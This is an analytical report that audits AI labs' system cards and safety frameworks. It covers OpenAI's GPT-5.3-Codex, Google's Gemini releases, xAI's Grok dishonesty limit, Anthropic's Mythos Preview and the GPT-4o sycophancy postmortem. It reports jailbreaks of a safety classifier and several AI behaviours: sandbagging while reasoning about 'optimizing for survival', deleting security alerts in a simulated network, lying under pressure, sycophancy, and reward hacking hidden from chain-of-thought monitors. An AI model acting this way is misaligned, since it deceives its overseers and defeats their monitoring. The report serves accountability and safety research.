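Red-teamers spent the 3,526 hours attacking one safeguard, the Safety Reasoner, a separate AI model that checks users' requests and the main model's answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In the first campaign, they spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and submitted 21, of which 6 worked on all the test requests and 14 on most. In the second, they spent 2,151 hours looking for dangerous content that the Safety Reasoner failed to block. They filed 279 reports, and expert reviewers confirmed 132.

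OpenAI ran both campaigns on checkpoints of GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex. The framework does not specify a checkpoint, so this departs from readers' expectations more than it breaches the framework. It may not matter much, since the Safety Reasoner is separate from the model it monitors, although the Safety Reasoner could handle a newer model's answers less well. OpenAI also changed the Safety Reasoner's configuration a few times during the tests and has since updated the policy on what counts as dangerous.

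OpenAI judged the jailbreaks "not blocking", meaning they were no reason to delay the release. Its other safeguards make this defensible, because a user who gets past the Safety Reasoner once may still lose their account later. But the framework says that OpenAI identifies an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, and the card gives none for the Safety Reasoner, so a reader cannot tell how many complete jailbreaks would have stopped the release.

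Two government bodies also had early access to GPT-5.3-Codex. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model's hacking abilities and used it to find new bugs in real software. The UK AI Security Institute also attacked the Safety Reasoner and developed a universal jailbreak after about ten hours of manual work. The jailbreak succeeded on roughly 78% of a set of forbidden requests when the attacker could try each one up to 200 times.

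OpenAI infers from its own campaigns that getting past the Safety Reasoner takes "a high level of effort", but ten hours is not much effort. The institute's result is less alarming because its staff are presumably much better at this than most attackers, and 200 attempts might attract attention in real use. The result is still the best evidence in the card on this safeguard, because the testers did not work for OpenAI.

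### Small discrepancies and a harmless deviation

A reader can also check the card against itself. In the text on simulated networks, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the only earlier model to solve a scenario called Leaked Token. In the results table, that model failed the scenario and GPT-5.2-Codex passed it. The overall pass rates match the table. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 53.33%, or 8 of 15 scenarios including Leaked Token, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 60%, or 9 of 15 without it. The sentence in the text is therefore apparently wrong. The mistake doesn't affect the release, but it suggests that readers should trust a card's data over its prose.

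The deviation on refusals seems harmless. OpenAI's framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, since a refusal can hide an ability. GPT-5.3-Codex declined or gave a deliberately limited answer on 8.3% of the questions in one biology test. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such answers as successes. This can only make the model look more capable, so it serves the same purpose as the declared step.

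Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that the model sometimes sandbagged, meaning it deliberately underperformed, on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, it reasoned about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding restrictions on its deployment. The framework offers two potential responses, a better test method or a cautious upper limit, but OpenAI does not describe either. In biology this probably changed nothing, because OpenAI already treated the model as High. It could matter more for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI used the model's test scores to rule out High.

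### The clause on internal use

The public dispute is about the two rows on misalignment. OpenAI's framework has a table with one column for risks and another for safeguards. If a model is High in cybersecurity and OpenAI deploys it internally on a large scale, the safeguards column calls for "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment."

The risk column describes two dangers. Attackers could automate and scale up their work, and a model could get past OpenAI's own controls, such as sandboxes and monitoring, which would weaken the company's ability to manage every other risk. The description of the second danger begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI uses this term to mean the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient to cause the kind of harm a High model could cause.

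In the card, OpenAI says it monitors all internal use of Codex through its standard software. The monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that it examines the model's actions after they happen. OpenAI says it therefore does not prevent harm well enough to be "adequate for a Safeguards Report" on the risks of internal use. In a note at the end of the section, OpenAI writes that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had intended to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy.

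Nolan reported that The Midas Project alleged the model had triggered the requirement and that OpenAI did not appear to have put the safeguards in place. The group argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law, including SB 53, and that the model had completed its full testing and governance process. Its spokesperson said that the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in proxy tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

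The documents establish that OpenAI treated the model as High, used it internally, and monitored that use in a way it considered inadequate for a Safeguards Report. They also establish that the safeguards column had contained no condition about autonomy since April 2025, and that OpenAI published its narrower reading on the day it released the model.

OpenAI describes alignment training and evaluations, so the documents do not show that it had no safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI does not say whether it prepared a report on misalignment, so the table lists the report as unreported. The natural inference is that it did not prepare one, because it argues that the framework did not require the safeguards. It is also unclear from the card whether internal use was "large-scale", a term that the framework does not define. Monitoring of all internal Codex use suggests that it was, and OpenAI's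 published defence does not rely on the scale of use.

### Which reading is better

OpenAI's reading has some support in the framework. The heading of the safeguards column describes the entries as "risk-specific", and the only risk in that row involving a misaligned model mentions autonomy. Under the framework, staff are also supposed to work out how harm could plausibly occur in a particular deployment before they choose safeguards. If a model cannot act alone for long, safeguards against prolonged autonomous action would achieve little.

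The stricter reading fits the text better, though. A condition in the description of a risk does not normally limit the requirement next to it. AI Lab Watch reviewed the framework in April 2025, before anyone had a stake in this release, and took cybersecurity to be the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI lists a report on misalignment as its potential response to long-range autonomy in a model that is High in any category. If the cybersecurity clause also depends on autonomy, it mostly repeats that response, but as a firm requirement.

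The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims staff can make when they argue that a misaligned model would be safe enough. This suggests that OpenAI should have made the argument in a Safeguards Report, with evidence and a review by the Safety Advisory Group, instead of treating it as a reason the safeguards weren't needed. OpenAI may have done something close to this, since its spokesperson mentioned the group's judgement. The card does not mention that judgement, so a reader cannot tell whether the group saw a written case or only gave an opinion.

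### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the answer depends on the model's autonomy, and there is little public evidence about that. OpenAI writes that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and had to rely on proxies such as Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It gives neither a score on that benchmark nor a pass mark, so it states its conclusion without the results to support it.

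Other results in the card are mixed. OpenAI took the attacks on simulated networks as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one of them, the model set off security alerts, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts. The US centre saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis. But the model solved none of Irregular's most realistic multi-stage scenarios, and OpenAI's simulated networks are easier than real ones because nobody is actively defending them. The model may plausibly have fallen short of OpenAI's definition, which even includes deceiving people where an attack calls for it, but the card doesn't contain enough evidence to show that it did.

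The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Leading the benchmarks doesn't show that the model crossed an absolute threshold, since a model can rank first and still be below one. But the argument does give OpenAI a reason to say where the threshold is.

OpenAI also applied two standards of proof. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but treated it as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading of the clause. This is not a violation, because the framework does not require the same caution for abilities that OpenAI is still studying. But it is hard to justify, particularly since Apollo had noted that the model's skill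 at sabotage may reduce confidence in arguments that the model is safe because it lacks an ability.

Later experience supports more caution about such tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model. That was a different model, so the episode does not establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

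### What has happened since

No regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the charge. In February, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project repeated the accusation in July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems. The models had reportedly worked for days without human direction, so Johnston argued that OpenAI could no longer cite a lack of autonomy as its reason, and he asked where the safeguards were. Nolan reported that OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached the Critical level.

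In August, the attorneys general of 15 states, not including California, wrote to OpenAI about the break-in (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Their letter does not mention GPT-5.3-Codex, but they told OpenAI to preserve all records of its policies, procedures and oversight for safe model evaluations. Such records could eventually show what internal committees saw and when, though the attorneys general did not ask OpenAI to hand them over.

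OpenAI had promised to clarify its intended meaning in a future version of the framework, but its September post on Astra still relied on the existing version. The disputed clause may matter less for newer models because of the process for internal use that OpenAI described in November.

### Audits of cards so far

Nobody appears to have reconstructed a lab's full development process from its system cards, as Politowski and colleagues did for games using postmortems. Existing checks are narrower. The Midas Project compared one card with one clause and found a possible violation, but it did not examine how OpenAI handled the other steps. Critics also tend to pick clauses that look broken, so a collection of such cases would overstate how often labs deviate. Stelling and colleagues and AI Lab Watch assessed labs' frameworks rather than their conduct.

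Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has a section in which Claude reviews the alignment assessment. This review could catch errors in the write-up, but it cannot replace an outside audit, because the lab trained Claude and is also assessing it.

A full reconstruction would also need the order of events. The GPT-5.3-Codex card supports only a partial timeline, and the position of the undated rows is a guess.

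| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About September 2025 | OpenAI begins monitoring internal use of its models |
| December 2025 | Red-teamers start testing the Safety Reasoner with GPT-5.2 Thinking |
| January 2026 | Red-teamers finish, using GPT-5.2-Codex |
| ? | OpenAI's staff begin using GPT-5.3-Codex |
| ? | Irregular, Apollo and the two government bodies test the model |
| ? | OpenAI notices that the clause on internal use is ambiguous |
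| ? | The Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards against misuse sufficient |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases the model and publishes the card |

Without dates, the card doesn't show whether the Safety Advisory Group considered the model's autonomy before staff began using it widely or only when somebody was drafting the card. The timing matters for the dispute because an early review would mean OpenAI made a judgement in time, even if outsiders may disagree with it, while a late one would mean it found its reason afterwards.

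## Missing, late and reinterpreted steps at other releases, and how common they are

Google, xAI and Anthropic have faced accusations similar to the one against OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex. Most of the detailed accounts come from critics who want stricter rules. The companies' published documents support many of the critics' facts, but the critics sometimes got a detail wrong or left out a clause that helps the company.

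### Gemini 2.5 Pro and the missing card

In July 2023, Google and six other AI companies promised the White House a public report on every major release of a model more powerful than the current state of the art. Each report was to include safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. Google made similar promises under a G7 code of conduct later that year and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024.

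Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, though it called the model its most capable yet. On 2 April, a spokesperson said that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said the company considered the model an "experimental" release, according to the campaign group PauseAI. Google published a card in mid-April, about three weeks after the launch.

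The "experimental" label is a weak excuse because anyone could use the model for free, and the pledge, as Nolan and Kahn quote it, makes no exception for experimental models. But the quoted text sets no deadline, so Google could call its report forthcoming for a long time without clearly breaking the pledge.

Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would put a car or a plane on the market and look into its safety afterwards. Her comparison treats testing that wasn't reported as if it had been skipped.

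Google also did not answer when asked whether British or American government testers had examined the model, although it had given the British institute earlier versions of Gemini. At Seoul it had promised to explain how outsiders take part in its risk assessments, "if at all". That wording lets Google choose not to use outside testers but still requires it to tell the public whether it did, so Google may have broken the promise by not answering.

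### Gemini 3 Deep Think and the earlier model's tests

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason at greater length. The update scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Google promises in its Frontier Safety Framework to carry out new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The article presents the findings of the Midas Project, which asked Google whether it had published any such evaluations.

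A spokesperson first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, Google added that it had run additional safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, a commentary on Google's next release, the company's corrected position was that it did not think the update technically triggered the framework, but it had done extra testing anyway and would share the results shortly.

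Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, with its own card, a week after the Deep Think update. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on this newer model. If so, Google vouched for Deep Think using tests of a different model. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Gallagher's score comparison exaggerates the effect of the update. The 31.1% is the score for Gemini 3 Pro without Deep Think, so the gap includes the effect of the mode as well as the update. The version of Gemini 3 Deep Think that Google had announced the previous November would be a fairer baseline.

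Google's own practice is better evidence against its reading. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* separately covers an earlier version of the mode and describes a comprehensive review under the Frontier Safety Framework, according to The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks*. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Google said it was giving safety testers access to the first Gemini 3 Deep Think before subscribers got it. The company evidently thought that extra reasoning could change the risks.

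In February, Google fell back on its *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which assesses how Gemini 3 Pro could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon. A model that reasons much better might help in ways the report did not cover. Google may have tested for this in its additional evaluations, but it didn't tell the Midas Project what they tested. Under the coding scheme used for GPT-5.3-Codex, those evaluations count as asserted only.

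Reusing an earlier evaluation is sometimes sensible. If a lab fixes a formatting bug, repeating months of work with weapons experts would be a waste. A lab that reuses results should publish its reasons for thinking they still hold, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

### Grok Code Fast 1 and the 50% limit

In its Risk Management Framework, published on 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) made a promise that was unusually easy to check. It would deploy a model only if the model's dishonesty rate on the MASK benchmark was below 50%.

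In MASK, a model gets the same question in a neutral setting and under pressure to lie. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (AI Lab Watch) gives an example in which the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The model has lied if it tells the tourist yes but answers no in the neutral setting. xAI's dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it.

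Six days after the framework came out, xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported a rate of 71.9% in a test of the final release checkpoint.

The card doesn't mention the limit. It says that the result does not "currently pose serious concerns", because xAI designed the model for programming and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Gallagher writes that xAI considered the limit inapplicable, but the card doesn't quite make that argument. xAI's explanation is also hard to reconcile with the card's stated reason for the test, which is that customers *can* use the model for general chat.

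AI Lab Watch slightly overstates the limit when it argues that it applied "full stop", whatever a model's purpose or abilities. At the end of the framework, xAI allows that for some types of release the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. Its example is giving trusted defenders a model with dangerous hacking skills, but it sold Grok Code Fast 1 through partners and its interface for businesses. xAI does not invoke the exception in the card. Unless it judged privately that the benefits outweighed the risks, it broke its own rule within a week of publishing it.

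A second condition in the framework is that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on a biology and chemistry benchmark developed with the research group SecureBio. The card reports that the model answered none of the harmful requests in a broader refusal test, but gives no result for the SecureBio benchmark.

The breach probably didn't make anyone less safe. AI Lab Watch points out that MASK measures whether a model lies when its instructions push it to, which has little to do with whether it would escape human control. A model secretly pursuing its own goals might still answer honestly during a test. The limit was also lenient because it counted only lies, and a model can avoid lying without being honest. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the questions, answered 14% honestly, and evaded or otherwise avoided the rest. These flaws are a good reason to set a better limit, but they don't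 justify ignoring the one xAI had chosen.

xAI's later models mostly stayed just under it. Gallagher gives 49% for Grok 4.1 Thinking, which she calls an honesty rate but evidently means as the opposite. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in the catalogue of models that Microsoft offers customers, has 47% for Grok 4 Fast when it reasons before answering and 63% when it does not.

| Model | Test | Dishonesty rate | Limit at the time |
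|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Code Fast 1 | MASK | 71.9% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | MASK | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | MASK | 49% | Below 50% |
| Grok 4.6 | MASK-Rectified | 1.9% | None |

xAI kept the limit in December 2025, when it rewrote the framework to comply with California's SB 53. For the first half of 2026, then, a model above 50% could have put the company in breach of state law as well as its own policy. The limit is missing from the version that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. There the company promises to proceed only if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable, and gives no figure for dishonesty that a model could fail to meet.

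The test also changed. In April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) already used a modified version of MASK. In August, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reported 1.9% on "MASK-Rectified", which no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. This correction is reasonable, since a model playing a zoo's marketing assistant is arguably following instructions. But a reader can't tell how much of the drop from 71.9% comes from a more honest model and how much from more lenient grading. xAI could settle this by regrading Grok Code Fast 1 under the new rules.

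xAI also corrected the MASK result in the Grok 4.6 card five days after releasing the model. The changelog lists the correction but not the earlier figure.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the word "publicly"

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic's staff first got access to Mythos Preview. Under it, Anthropic periodically publishes a Risk Report on its models. If Anthropic "publicly" deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it must publish a discussion of how the new model changes the analysis.

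Anthropic published a risk discussion of Mythos on 7 April, when it announced that it was extending access to about 40 more organisations. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, and its update on the model's risks also mentions an earlier release to a small set of outside customers. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on LessWrong, argues that the discussion came too late, because if sharing the model with 40 organisations counted as public deployment, so did sharing it with the first partners.

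The dispute is mainly over what "publicly" means, rather than over the facts. Anthropic could answer that a limited research programme for a few companies isn't public but a wider, openly announced one is. It could also answer that neither release was public and that it published the discussion voluntarily, which would make the discussion early. Both readings are defensible. Anthropic does not appear to have replied to the post.

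Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 2 April, between the two releases, so version 3.0 applied to the partners' early access and version 3.1 to the announcement. This probably makes no difference, since Anthropic describes its changes to the policy's text as minor.

Anthropic must also publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model it uses only internally poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. It published 42 days after staff got access, so it met this deadline only if it made the determination on or after 8 March. The LessWrong post guesses that Anthropic would consider itself compliant, but whether it was depends on a date that only the company knows.

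The post calls all this partly nitpicking, with little bearing on catastrophic risk. Its author worries more about the possibility of "an organizational inability to create and follow a checklist". I think the policy also makes such disputes more likely, because one deadline runs from an undefined event and the other from an unannounced decision.

### Four kinds of gap

Nolan and Kahn report that OpenAI launched Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, in early 2025 and published its system card weeks later. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and did not tell Fortune (2025) whether one existed. It published a card for the model in August. xAI was also late with its framework. In a February 2025 draft, it promised an updated version within three months, but took six.

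| Kind of gap | What the lab does | Cases | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | Releases a model without any account of its safety testing | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, at launch | Publication |
| Late document | Publishes after the release or after its own deadline | Deep Research; xAI's framework; Mythos Preview, if early access was public | Publication |
| Borrowed evaluation | Relies on tests of an earlier model | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Testing |
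| Exemption by interpretation | Treats a rule as not covering the release | GPT-5.3-Codex; Grok Code Fast 1 | Safeguards and the release decision |

These categories overlap. A missing document usually becomes a late one if people keep complaining, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Google reused an existing evaluation for Deep Think and also interpreted its framework as not requiring a new one. A lab that calls a release experimental is also using interpretation to try to avoid a duty to publish.

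Exemptions by interpretation are probably the most important kind, because they can remove a safeguard rather than just delay a report. A company has a strong motive to interpret its own rule generously when the alternative is a costly pause. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, as saying that it created an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

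Five of the eight cases are about publication. Only the Deep Think case is mainly about testing, and Google says it did test the update. None of the eight cases shows that a lab skipped a test it had promised.

Outsiders can see when a system card is missing but rarely when a test is, so these cases don't show that labs test more reliably than they publish. The case against xAI is possible only because xAI published the 71.9% figure. A company that ran MASK and withheld the result would have faced a milder charge.

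### How common are broken promises?

Estimating how often labs deviate from their declared process requires counting the promises they kept as well as those they broke. The Midas Project's public list covers only violations, and nobody appears to have counted both across companies.

The nearest substitute comes from projects that score many companies at once. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. It scores all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024 on each indicator, which gives 480 scores. A company gets a point if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contain enough evidence that it met the indicator. Leaks, journalism and outside analysis do not count.

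The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple, the last company to sign, scored lowest, at 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had the six highest scores.

Two of the researchers scored every pair independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. If each gave a point about 53% of the time, they would have agreed on about half the pairs by chance, so their agreement was moderate, though they call it substantial. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments, which is plausible for promises such as "protecting children".

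The average is also slightly too high, because eight companies received full marks for watermarking AI-generated images and sound although they don't make models that produce either. Without those 32 points, the average falls to 50%.

Wang and colleagues give the average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The data company Palantir seems to account for the whole difference. The text lists it among the companies with no points for security, but the detailed table gives it all three points. The average is 16.7% if Palantir gets zero and 22.9% if it gets full marks.

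### Disclosure and conduct

It would be wrong to conclude from the 53.3% that companies broke nearly half of their promises. A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no sufficient public evidence, and for seven of the eight commitments the companies had never promised to publish any. Suppose that companies carried out a share *p* of what they promised and published evidence for a share *d* of that. Their score is then

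*s* = *p* × *d*

A score of 53% could mean either that the companies kept 53% of their promises and documented everything they did, or that they kept all of their promises but documented only 53% of what they did. The score would be even less informative if some of the companies' statements were false.

The exception is the commitment to report publicly, because disclosure is what the companies promised. They averaged 64% on it. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps promote the models, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations. This is the strongest available evidence on prevalence, although it again concerns publication and covers only each company's flagship model.

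A good score did not guarantee that a company would publish a card with its next release. Google earned its point for safety evaluations with documents from before 2025, and three months later it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

Some companies judge their own record more favourably. Meta says that it fulfilled its commitment to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for public reporting, but they required information sharing to go beyond what everyone can read. Salesforce cites its rewards for people who find security flaws, but it received no point for including AI systems in the programme because it does not say that the programme covers them. Both disputes are about what the commitment means, as is the one over "publicly" at Anthropic. If asked, companies might also have provided information that isn't on their websites. When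 *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, six responded, but their replies are still the companies' own accounts.

Wang and colleagues modelled their method on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators, from the data and computing power used to build a model to its effects on society. The index is designed to measure only what companies disclose, so a low score shows only that a company discloses little. It is useful for comparing how much evidence companies give outsiders, but it cannot show which companies keep their promises.

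### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades nine companies on evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, sorted the evidence into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades for the areas they knew best. They could weigh the indicators as they liked, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

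| Company | Overall grade | Score out of 4.3 | Risk assessment | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- |

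The numerical scores are better than the letter grades for comparing companies, because the institute rounds down. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and xAI failed by 0.05.

The index mixes conduct with disclosure. For current harms, reviewers looked at safety benchmarks and documented incidents, so they could judge results as well as statements. For safety frameworks, they graded what companies had declared. The risk assessment area covers assessments that companies carried out as well as those they promised, but reviewers learned about the completed ones largely from system cards and companies' survey answers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and must assume official reports are true.

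Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Answering may have helped their grades by filling gaps in the evidence, but companies that take safety more seriously are probably also more willing to answer. xAI stopped answering with this edition and fell from fourth place to seventh, though its record on Grok Code Fast 1 suggests that not answering was not the only reason for the fall.

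Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and several panel members share its concerns. A less worried panel might give higher grades, particularly for preparing for systems that could escape human control, where no company scored above a D+. The panel's views probably affect the ranking less than they affect the grades.

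Mistral, a French company that lets customers download its models, objected to Axios that the index penalises open models. It said its customers decide how to adapt and deploy a model, and can build in the safety controls they need. The objection has some merit, because one indicator measures whether developers prevent customers from removing safeguards through further training, which is very hard for a company that hands over the model. But reviewers also failed Mistral on governance, and the institute's first recommendation to the company was to publish a full safety framework. A company that releases open models can still do that and answer a survey.

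## Process failures that labs discovered and reported later

Labs sometimes discover after a release that part of their process failed, and publish an account of the failure. Readers can then check whether the original release documents gave any sign of it. In most of the cases below, the documents gave no sign, usually because nobody at the lab had noticed the problem yet.

### GPT-4o and the testers who sensed a problem

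On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was not behaving as expected. They changed its system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

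OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, reads much like a game developer's postmortem. OpenAI says it reviewed the update through automated tests, hands-on testing by experienced staff, safety tests, and a trial with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update, choosing the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

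No test in OpenAI's release process measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk for a while, and OpenAI explicitly discourages sycophancy in its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work had not been added to the release process. OpenAI had therefore declared the behaviour it wanted but no step to check for it. Conformance checking would probably have found nothing wrong with this release, because the team seems to have carried out every listed step.

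OpenAI also broke no rule when it overruled its testers. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress. It has since promised to block launches over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the only evidence is a tester's judgement. The promise is sensible, but outsiders will find it hard to check because they would need to know what the testers had said.

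There is no system card to compare with the postmortem, because OpenAI publishes cards for big launches and had expected this update to be fairly subtle. It did not announce the update proactively and admits that its release notes contained too little information. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial alone. One sentence in the release notes about training on users' ratings would have given outsiders a reason to test for flattery.

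### Why it matters who grades a chain of thought

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since reported a training error that would be much harder for users to notice. In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another AI model) scores each of the model's attempts at a task. If the grader sees only the model's actions and final answer, training puts little direct pressure on how the model writes its reasoning. But if the grader also reads the reasoning and penalizes anything suspicious, the model can raise its score either by behaving better or by no longer writing down what it is doing.

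Suppose a model earns 0.4 points on average for honest work on a programming task and 1 point for cheating by tampering with the tests. The lab subtracts 0.8 points whenever the model mentions cheating in its reasoning.

| What the model does | Average score |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.4 |
| Cheats and mentions it | 0.2 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1.0 |

The penalty makes cheating that the model mentions in its chain of thought less rewarding than honest work, as the lab intended. But cheating without mentioning it still scores highest, so training pushes the model towards that. A monitor that reads the chain of thought would then flag less cheating, even if the model cheated as much as before.

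*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without properly doing the task, became 26% more common in the model's solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% rarer in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

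If the 26% is a rise in the number of hacks, then 100 hacks at the start became 126 at the end. By this rough estimate, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. So the penalty did little to reduce even the open hacking.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a production model.

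### The error in Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic reported that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task). The error affected only tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases, the code with access included preference models, which score responses by what people are likely to prefer. The same error had affected the training of the earlier models Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

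The reward code had access to the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes. The reasoning probably changed the score in fewer of them, because some of that code presumably did not use it and, for instance, checked only whether the final answer was correct. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly affected how the model reasons.

One result in the system card is consistent with such an effect. The SHADE-Arena test requires a model to complete a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never managed this when they reasoned at length, while Mythos Preview succeeded in roughly 4% of attempts. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did better because it kept the side task out of its written reasoning. Training on chains of thought could teach a model to do this, but a more capable model might also learn it in other ways. A commenter on a blog post about the error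 wondered whether Claude controls its reasoning better on software engineering than on the three affected kinds of task. Anthropic could test this.

In the system card, published the same day as the risk update, Anthropic mentions only an "incident" that could have influenced how Mythos Preview and other recent models use their reasoning, and refers readers to the update for details. Readers of the card alone would not have learned what the incident was or how many episodes it affected. Still, Anthropic disclosed the fault when it announced the model, which labs did not do in most of the other cases.

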